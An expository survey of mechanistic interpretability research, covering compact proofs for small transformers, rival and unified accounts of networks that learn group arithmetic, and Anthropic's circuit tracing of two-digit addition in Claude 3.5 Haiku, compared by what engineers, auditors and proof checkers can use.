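The attention scores come from multiplying four tables together. Gross and colleagues could simplify the product accurately, but multiplying the tables in full takes up a large part of the computation. Simplifying each table first left four small remainders, and they had to assume these combined in the worst way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial.

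This gets worse in bigger networks, as an invented example shows. If each step of a calculation can be off by 5 per cent, the result can be off by about 22 per cent after four steps and about 600 per cent after 40, in the worst case. If the errors were random and unrelated, many would cancel, and a typical error after 40 steps would be only about 32 per cent. But we can't rely on this in a proof unless we also prove that the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why they cancel that people could follow.

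The engineer can describe another step in the models in a word, "copying", but Gross and colleagues could not compress it. Each model represents every number with a list of 32 values, yet it has to copy 64 different numbers. The researchers did not fully understand how it does this, and they found no way to put a limit on the copying step without multiplying out its tables.

| Detail | Engineer | Proof checker |
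|---|---|---|
| Order of the numbers | Can ignore it | Needs a result that holds for the worst order |
| Direct path | Can ignore it | Needs a tight limit on its effect |
| Smaller patterns in the attention scores | Can ignore them | Needs a tight limit on their effect |
| How the model copies numbers | Can say that it copies | Needs the tables multiplied out |
| Rounding in the computer's arithmetic | Can ignore it | Needs a separate proof |

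Nobody has supplied the last item. The mathematical argument is about exact numbers, whereas a computer rounds its results. Gross and colleagues explain how to account for the rounding but leave the work for later. Until someone does it, a strict proof checker could accept their result for an idealised version of the model but not for the program that actually runs.

### One mechanism behind all the short proofs

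Despite these differences, the engineer's and the proof checker's explanations are complementary, and both come from the same weights. The cubic proof and the hundred sub-cubic ones all use the same account of the mechanism, to varying degrees. Each takes what the engineer knows and adds a bound on the effect of what she left out.

The proofs also help to show whether the account is accurate. A single pattern describes the attention scores better in some models than in others. When Gross and colleagues applied the same type of proof to all 151 models, the models that fit the pattern better tended to get tighter guarantees. The trend was clearest for one group of proofs, where it accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation. The evidence that faithful accounts give tighter guarantees is therefore only suggestive, and it comes from a single task.

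Across different types of proof, however, those that use more of the mechanism have weaker guarantees, because the researchers used their understanding to shorten the proofs, and shortening a proof usually discards information. A fair comparison between two accounts of a network therefore has to consider the length of the proof as well as the guarantee.

An auditor could use this to check a developer's account without trusting it. If the account is wrong, the guarantee will probably be weak, but it will still be true. However, a weak guarantee doesn't show that the account is wrong. The account behind the sub-cubic proofs is largely correct, yet they guarantee only 70 per cent accuracy for models that are right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

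In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations in general. They compared them with three other approaches, including circuits, on qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good explanation. Compact proofs did well because they directly reward both accuracy and simplicity, even though improving one usually worsens the other. They were also the only approach to score above the lowest mark for appealing to general laws. Jaburi contributed part of a proof to Gross and colleagues' paper, so he is not a neutral judge. But he and Ayonrinde acknowledge that nobody knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

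### Proofs for networks with MLP blocks

The models that find the largest number have no MLP blocks, which are harder to compress. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the approach to a small transformer with an MLP block. This transformer adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the MLP block and what comes out, but they confirmed the step in between by trying every input.

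Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in the block works out the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Added together, the rectangles approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the model uses. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

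Once the researchers knew this, they could put an upper limit on the block's error by checking how well the rectangles fit the curve, instead of trying every pair of numbers. The time needed grows only in proportion to the number of weights. They set a modest standard, counting a limit as informative if it is smaller than the quantity the block is meant to compute. Still, the discovery is useful to an engineer as well as to a proof checker, whereas Gross and colleagues said their own proofs had not led to any qualitatively new insight.

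Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for particular tasks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how, in principle, they could avoid this with a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the activations of several layers as combinations of one shared list of features. The proof follows the features from layer to layer and keeps a running limit on the error:

new limit ≤ K × old limit + error added by this layer

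K is the most the layer can magnify an existing error. If every layer could double the error and added 0.01 of its own, the limit would exceed 10 after ten layers. The guarantees are informative for single MLP layers but not for whole models, even though the language model in the main experiments had only 33 million parameters. The same paper notes that, for networks that learn group arithmetic, a more detailed account gave a tighter guarantee without a longer proof.

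Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at each neuron accounts for about 30 per cent of the total on average. Adding a training penalty raised this share to 60 per cent and barely affected how well the crosscoder reproduced the activations. This suggests that researchers can shape an explanation to suit a proof checker, instead of trying to prove things with one written for people.

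### Circuits with certificates

A proof can also be about a circuit rather than a whole model's accuracy. Earlier searches, such as the one that found the copying circuits in Pythia, tested their circuits on a limited number of inputs and replacement values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verification software to cover continuous ranges of both.

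They offer three kinds of guarantee. The first is that the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the full network's for every input in a region, such as all slightly altered versions of a given image. The second is that this also holds when the parts outside the circuit take any values they could reach on inputs in such a region. This again covers the worst case for the unexplained parts, but excludes values those inputs could never produce. The third is that the circuit is minimal in a defined sense.

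Hadad and colleagues obtain the first guarantee by placing a copy of the circuit next to the full network and feeding both the same input. They then use the verifier to check whether any input in the region could make the two outputs differ by more than the chosen distance. They tested the method on image models commonly used to evaluate verifiers. The new circuits came with proof that they would keep matching the network under small changes to the input, whereas circuits found by sampling-based methods could stop matching after even tiny changes.

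This guarantee is much narrower than the one Gross and colleagues sought, which covers every possible input to the model. An engineer also can't learn from it what the circuit computes.

It also doesn't make the circuit unique, as one of Hadad and colleagues' examples shows. A toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines six components with XOR to produce x₂. The first component equals x₂, so it is a perfect circuit by itself. The second equals x₁ and the fourth equals x₁ XOR x₂, so together they also produce x₂, though neither does alone. We could prove that both circuits are faithful on every input, although they have no component in common. The first circuit is the smallest possible, so it meets the strongest of the paper's four definitions of minimality. The second meets the next strongest, because no part of it can be removed without breaking it. A developer who reports that a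 circuit is "provably minimal" should therefore say which definition she used.

### Estimates instead of worst cases

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that proofs will ever cover large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof must allow for every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. It is also very hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0, although everyone would guess so.

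ARC wants to replace proofs with what it calls heuristic explanations. These give a best estimate by assuming that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and the estimate changes if someone later finds another one. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation for the model that finds the largest number. It follows roughly the same reasoning as the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst, and its estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees.

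These explanations are mathematical objects, and no person would need to read them. ARC hopes a computer could find them automatically, much as training finds a network's weights. To compare explanations, it proposes adding the bits of surprise that remain in a behaviour after each explanation to the bits needed to specify that explanation. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE.

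| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is usually TRUE | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs contributes one bit of surprise, because the output could have been TRUE or FALSE. The last explanation removes all the surprise, since either a statement or its opposite must be true. In this case it is also a proof, but ARC does not expect that in general. The scores depend on what we expected beforehand. For example, the final OR gate takes one bit to specify only if AND and OR were equally likely, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent assumption would be for a trained network.

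The theory is also unfinished. ARC has rejected one way to formalise the idea that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable, and has not settled on a replacement. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director says its 2026 plans rest on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, and he thinks this is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, and he thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

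If ARC succeeded, a single explanation too large for anyone to read could answer questions from many audiences, as proponents of a single model hope. But a proof checker would reject its answers because new evidence could overturn them. A regulator worried about deliberate concealment would also need to be careful, since a developer could have planted the kind of connection that the method assumes is absent. ARC expects to have to search for explanations during a model's training, partly to catch such hidden behaviour.

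## Networks that learn group arithmetic, and attempts to unify rival accounts of them

Small networks that learn arithmetic offer the strongest test case for a single underlying model, partly because mathematicians completely understand the tasks. Researchers first proposed different algorithms to explain how these networks work, and later work looked for one account that covers them all.

### Adding numbers by rotating a circle

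Addition modulo n keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2 rather than 14. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that small transformers learn to do this by turning addition into rotation. On the clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

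The networks use several circles at once. On a circle with frequency f, the numbers from 0 to n − 1 wind round f times. To choose an answer c for inputs a and b, the network adds up a score over its frequencies:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The correct answer scores 1 for each frequency, the highest possible score. If n is 59 and the network uses only f = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.994, so the correct answer's lead is tiny. With f = 17 added, that answer scores only 0.76 out of 2, but an answer off by seven still scores 1.73. More frequencies would widen the gap.

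*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of this idea. The "clock" version adds the angles, as above. The "pizza" version averages the positions of the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. The table compares the two versions for four pairs of inputs that all add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock.

| Inputs | Clock version | Pizza version |
|---|---|---|
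| 1 and 3 | On the circle at 4 | 87% of the way from the centre towards 2 |
| 12 and 4 | On the circle at 4 | 50% of the way towards 2 |
| 11 and 5 | On the circle at 4 | At the centre |
| 7 and 9 | On the circle at 4 | 87% of the way towards 8 |

A pizza network therefore has to treat opposite directions, such as 2 and 8, as the same answer. When the two inputs are nearly opposite on a circle, it also gets little or no signal from that circle and has to rely on circles where they are closer together. An engineer looking for likely errors would want to know about this weakness, which the clock version doesn't have.

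Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings could lead it to learn a different algorithm from the same training data, and that some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel. If two networks use different algorithms, the accounts of them aren't rivals, because each could be right about its own network. The finding was still a problem for the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar solutions. If the hypothesis is false, researchers can't assume that an explanation of one network holds for the next.

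### Two accounts of networks that combine shuffles

Addition modulo n is one example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards. A network can learn to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 14,400 ordered pairs of shuffles, and swapping the order within a pair usually changes the result.

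In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that networks learn to represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. For example, a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones can record where each card goes, and the sum of its diagonal counts the cards that stay in place. To test a candidate answer, the network combines the two input shuffles with the reverse of the candidate. The sum is 5 if the candidate is right, because every card ends up back in its place, and at most 3 if it is wrong, because a shuffle can't move just one card.

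The networks use irreducible representations, which are sets of matrices that cannot be split into smaller ones. For addition of numbers on a circle, these matrices are rotations, so Chughtai and colleagues could treat the trigonometric algorithm as a special case of their own algorithm.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network and proposed a different algorithm. They found that a neuron's weights are nearly constant within families of shuffles called cosets. A typical family contains the 24 shuffles that put a particular card in a particular place. The neuron is close to zero when the combined shuffle belongs to its family. Otherwise it is active and favours the 96 shuffles outside the family. Many such neurons together can rule out every answer except the right one.

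These accounts were rivals, because they gave different answers to the question of how the same networks combine two shuffles.

### One account that explains both sets of observations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that both earlier teams had missed. The simplest version of their account works as if each of the five places had a numerical tag. The network needs at least one neuron for every combination of a card and a final place, which makes at least 25.

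Suppose the first shuffle puts card 1 in place 3. The second shuffle then moves the card in place 3 to place 2 and the card in place 5 to place 4. Let place 3 have the tag −1 and place 5 the tag 2.

- The neuron for "card 1 ends in place 2" compares the place the card reaches after the first shuffle with the place from which the second shuffle fills place 2. Both are place 3, so the difference between the tags is 0 and the neuron is inactive.
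- The neuron for "card 1 ends in place 4" compares place 5 with place 3. The difference is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the neuron is active and lowers the score of every answer that puts card 1 in place 4.

If a difference is negative, the neuron outputs 0. A neuron can therefore be active only when its card does not end up in its place, so these neurons never lower the correct answer's score. Every wrong answer has its score lowered by at least one neuron, as long as all the tags are different.

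This explains what both earlier teams saw. The second shuffle affects the "place 4" neuron only through which place it moves to place 4, so the 24 shuffles that move place 5 there all have the same effect, as in the coset account. The weights are combinations of entries from a single irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they have the new structure. The earlier accounts lacked a precise description of how the neurons work together.

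The new account also solved the earlier research's puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the shuffles much more often than another of the same size. The common one needs only 25 neurons, while the other needs 100.

### Testing the combined account with a proof

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the shuffling task and tried to turn each account into a compact proof of accuracy, like those for the models that find the largest number. For the combined account, the program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. Because this network is symmetric, the correct answer leads by the same amount on every input, so one run is enough to find the lead. The program then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones on each input, and counts the inputs where the lead is larger than this limit.

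| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account alone | 0% | Not reported |

The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4 per cent but varied sharply between networks. The combined account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee for any network from the earlier explanations alone. The coset explanation left too many details open, and the program had to assume the worst case for each.

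Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the combined account. In some, the tags varied from neuron to neuron, and in others, neurons were missing for some combinations of card and place. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that Chughtai and Stander had reported. A network can therefore have those properties without anyone fully understanding it, and Wu and colleagues noticed this gap because the proofs failed.

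The proof was about three times faster than trying every input, but this excludes the time spent finding the structure in each network. The researchers ran the least reliable step of that search several times per network and kept the version that gave the best guarantee. The saving should grow with the size of the group because, with the same number of neurons, doubling the number of group elements makes trying every input take about eight times as long and the proof about four times. The account fits some groups less well. For a group of 60 shuffles of five cards, 78 per cent of the networks departed from it.

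Interventions were less informative than the proofs. Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by altering the network. Reversing the sign of one input's weights, for example, reduced accuracy to zero. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53. The coset account cannot apply to these networks because 53 is prime, but every test changed their performance in the same direction as before. An auditor who replicated the original results would have learned little about whether the coset account was right.

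### A more abstract algorithm for modular addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to reconcile the clock and the pizza by describing both more abstractly. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which explains why parity and the remainder after dividing by 3 were enough to identify a number from 0 to 5. A network could similarly add modulo 66 by finding and combining the remainders after dividing by 6 and by 11, but this can't work for a prime such as 67.

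McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version instead. For example, a neuron whose response to a number a is cos(2π × 11a/66) responds identically to every multiple of 6. If we replace 66 with 67, the response is 1 at 0, 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12, so these numbers are nearly interchangeable. The researchers call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency roughly narrows down the answer, and several together single it out.

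They also prove how many frequencies are enough in an idealised network that chooses them at random. The correct answer will lead every wrong answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Five frequencies are enough for a 90 per cent chance of a lead greater than 0.1m when n is 59, and eleven are enough when n is 59,000. This fits the three to eight frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their networks. In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

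The team trained networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron closely followed a simple wave in each input, whether the network's design was associated with the clock or the pizza. Replacing the neurons with exact waves did not change accuracy across a wide range of training settings, although later layers of transformers needed a second type of wave.

This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common, but the idea of an approximate coset adds less than it may seem to. A wave is positive along a continuous stretch of its circle, and the definition counts any such stretch as an approximate coset. Because the neurons follow waves, they are almost bound to be active on approximate cosets.

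### Whether clock networks are really pizza networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim about the same networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one labelled a clock and the other a pizza. In each, they plotted the activity of a group of first-layer neurons with the same frequency. Two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in this activity in both networks, and the points formed the disc that the pizza account predicts.

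When a network keeps the two inputs separate before its first layer, its neurons instead preserve both positions on the circle, which produces a doughnut-shaped surface called a torus. Averaging the two positions flattens the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat all the designs as versions of one map from a torus to a circle.

Their own statistics suggest that the clock and pizza designs are nearly the same but not identical. They trained hundreds of networks and compared where the neurons responded most strongly, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The clock and pizza designs were only 0.034 apart, a small but statistically significant difference, while each was 0.17 to 0.20 from the design that keeps the inputs separate. On one of the measures that Zhong and colleagues had invented to distinguish the two algorithms, the distance was 0.775, labelled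 a very strong difference in the paper's appendix. Some neurons in the clock design also contained a wave in a + b, as the clock account predicts.

Other researchers still distinguish clock networks from pizza networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies another of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which is high when the correct answer's score does not depend on the gap between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues reported 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network. The networks in the newer study all scored between 0.976 and 0.990, clearly on the clock side. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with a torus also score high, so the measure alone can't show that a network is a clock. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether we classify networks by the shape of their first-layer activity or by how their outputs behave.

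Recent theoretical work supports the shared mathematics more strongly than it supports a single detailed mechanism. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory of these wave-like solutions to all finite groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, and identifies which parts still hold when it does. But the irreducible representations a network learns vary with its random starting point, so *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting them as an open problem. An engineer who knows the general theory still has to inspect her network's weights to find out which representations it learned.

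### Unifying by adding detail and by removing it

Wu and colleagues reconciled two accounts of the same network by adding detail. If a network fits their account, a reader can derive the facts about representations and cosets from it, which is how the single-model view expects different explanations to relate. McCracken and colleagues instead removed detail to reconcile accounts of different networks. They compare their algorithm to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Nobody can tell from the abstract algorithm alone whether a particular network uses the clock or the pizza.

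| Account | What an engineer learns about the neurons | What a proof checker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Representations | Which representation each neuron uses | No useful guarantee so far |
| Cosets | Which family of shuffles each neuron detects | A guarantee of 0% |
| Combined account | Which card and place each neuron compares, if the network fits | At least 95% for 45 of 100 networks |
| Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem | That neurons divide into groups by frequency | No guarantee for a particular trained network |

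The engineer can use the combined account to predict the effect of a repair. If she deletes the neurons for card 1 and place 4, wrong answers that put card 1 in place 4 will lose one of their penalties, so those are the errors to look for. For modular addition, she can use the abstract algorithm to sort the neurons by frequency, but she needs the fitted waves from the same study to learn what each neuron does. She would also have to examine the rest of the network to learn whether it performs worse when the inputs are on opposite sides of a circle.

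The proof checker needs even more detail, such as Yip and colleagues' account of how the neurons in a modular-addition network approximate an integral. The theorem about frequencies concerns exact waves and randomly chosen frequencies and holds only with a certain probability, so it doesn't guarantee any one trained network's accuracy.

All these researchers could also use two centuries of group theory to recognise what the weights had in common. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) points out that the solutions in the earlier group studies were already well known, and that the researchers looked for evidence that the networks had learned them. Such help is rarely available for larger models, and someone who wants to reconcile two accounts of a language model may have no established theory that covers both.

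## Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from one causal graph to several accounts

Commercial language models also do arithmetic, although nobody trains them only for that. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku works internally. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to tasks ranging from rhyming to medical diagnosis.

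Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95. They then simplified their account several times, until Anthropic could describe it to the public in a few sentences. Different audiences could use different versions of the account.

An audience that only wants to know whether the model adds correctly needs none of these accounts. The model correctly answered all 10,000 sums of two numbers between 0 and 99 when the researchers wrote them in the form "calc: 36+59=". That settles the question for this format, but not for sums worded in other ways.

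### A stand-in for the model

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so a graph of neurons would be hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Its units, called features, are each inactive on most text, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on each token (a word or part of a word).

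Substituting the features for the MLP blocks produces a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads but imitates the original model imperfectly. The features' normalised error in reproducing the MLP outputs averaged 21.7 per cent for Haiku and 11.5 per cent for a smaller research model with 18 layers. Despite the lower error, the smaller model's replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because the researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. Errors also build up, because each layer works on what the earlier layers produce.

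To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model by adding back the difference between Haiku's MLP outputs and the features' outputs, and by fixing the attention patterns at their values in Haiku. These corrections force the resulting local replacement model to give exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt. Suppose an MLP block outputs 10 where the features give 8. The local model adds 2, and it keeps adding 2 even after an intervention that would change the difference. An exact match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

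### From millions of connections to a diagram

The researchers then draw an attribution graph of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Because the attention patterns are fixed, these strengths add up, so a feature that receives arrows of 3 and −1 has a total input of 2. No arrows lead into a correction, so the answer can't be traced back past one.

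The graph also leaves out why the attention heads attended to particular tokens, which for some prompts is the most important part. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. This typically leaves one node in ten and one arrow in 500, and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The table shows the choice they faced for one prompt, which asked the research model to complete an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from remaining parts of the graph other than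 corrections.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers sort features with similar roles into groups by hand. In one acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

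The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams account for. The diagrams leave out features that are necessary but dull, such as those that detect that the prompt is a maths problem. Someone could measure what each earlier simplification lost, but after the grouping a reader has to rely on the researchers' judgement.

### Three paths to 95

In the diagram for 36 + 59, one path uses approximate values. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates features for sums near 92. A second path uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding numbers with those endings, which activates features for sums ending in 5. A third path, of medium precision, helps determine the size of the sum.

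The rough path doesn't need to be accurate. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give the same answer.

The features in the middle of each path work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. A feature adds one contribution from each number and becomes active if the total f passes a threshold. It follows that

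f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers.

To test the diagram, the researchers changed groups of features in Haiku itself, setting each group to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would give. The diagram correctly predicted which path would be disrupted, but not the exact answer.

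The addition-table features also have uses that this diagram doesn't show. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the model's answer to 1998. An engineer who altered the feature to repair a sum could introduce wrong dates into reference lists.

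### What the model said about its own method

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They also traced how it produced 95 in this longer conversation and found the same set of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process that produced different methods.

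The school method and the parallel paths are rival explanations of how Haiku reached 95. The swap in the journal citation can't distinguish between them, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A better test would replace the feature for endings of 6 and 9 with one for endings of 1 and 3. If Haiku used the school method, it would have nothing to carry and would answer 84. If it used parallel paths, it would answer 94, the number ending in 4 that is closest to 92.

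The suppression experiments favour the parallel paths over the school method. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the ones column, yet the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly active when the researchers disrupted the last-digit path. Other researchers seemed to find a carry variable in a Llama model, but deleting it hardly affected the model's addition, which is also consistent with parallel paths.

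Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), written for the general public, describes one path that approximates the answer and another that determines the last digit precisely. It leaves out the path of medium precision. The article warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Readers are less likely to remember those warnings than the two paths.

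Readers who see only the successful examples may also overestimate the method. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes.

### Who could use each account

| Account | Whom it serves | Whom it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Local replacement model | A researcher calculating effects on one prompt | An auditor who treats the exact match as proof of the same mechanism |
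| Pruned graph | An engineer looking for features to edit | An engineer who assumes each feature does only what it does here |
| Diagram of grouped features | An auditor who wants to repeat the interventions | Anyone who thinks the diagram is complete |
| Anthropic's public description | A reader who wants the general idea | A regulator who takes it as a description of all the model's arithmetic |
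| Haiku's own explanation | A pupil learning to add | Anyone who asks how the model works |

A proof checker could not use any of them, because the graph describes one prompt and its corrections are fixed numbers, with no limit on how wrong they could be on other prompts. The auditor needs Anthropic's cooperation to check this finding, because Haiku's weights are not public. She can test the method on other models with the circuit-tracing tools that Anthropic later released as open-source software. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

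On the layered view, each account should follow from the more detailed one below it. That holds in the middle of this stack, where a computer calculates the graph from the local replacement model and prunes it by a fixed rule. It fails near the top, where people choose the groups and the wording, and at the bottom, where the replacement model only approximates Haiku.

### How closely the stand-in follows the model

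The gap between the graph and the model matters most, because it carries over into every account based on the graph. Ameisen and colleagues measured it by changing features and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly.

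They also made the same changes in the 18-layer research model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and a normalised error of about 0.4. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable about a feature's immediate effects than about long chains of effects, although audiences often want to hear about the long chains.

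Some successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. With attention patterns fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next feature is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so the more informative test is whether later steps also change as the graph predicts. The researchers often had to push features well beyond their normal range to change an answer, and they usually reported the layer where the effect was largest.

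Making a graph easier to read can make it less faithful. In a smaller relative of Haiku, researchers traced a prompt asking which country Copenhagen is in. A simpler transcoder, with separate features for each layer, showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. It also left out a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the model contains that loop, the shorter graph is wrong about how the model works.

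*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a more basic problem with how researchers test transcoders. It objects that they call a transcoder faithful if its outputs match the original's, though this test cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same output. This is a fair criticism of the output comparison, but it applies less well to the experiments inside Haiku, which can distinguish mechanisms that respond differently to a change. Even so, as the paper points out, the features in those experiments belong to the transcoder and only the effects belong to Haiku. A successful intervention shows that changing Haiku's activations along a feature's direction has an effect, but not that Haiku uses the feature as a unit.

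Work published in 2026 has mostly extended the same approach. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. On GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, its transcoders explained roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in what they imitated. The graphs had a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without going through a correction. Ameisen and colleagues reported a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one of their own graphs. The new scores are high, but they only measure how little of a graph consists of corrections, so interventions could still have different effects in the original model and its replacement.

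*DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to FLUX.1, a model that generates images. The researchers simultaneously replaced all 32 MLP blocks they were studying with transcoders, without any corrections, and generated images for 512 prompts. The images kept their composition, object positions and general style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges often changed. A designer might accept the replacement as an explanation of the layout, but someone investigating why the model draws malformed fingers could not rely on it.

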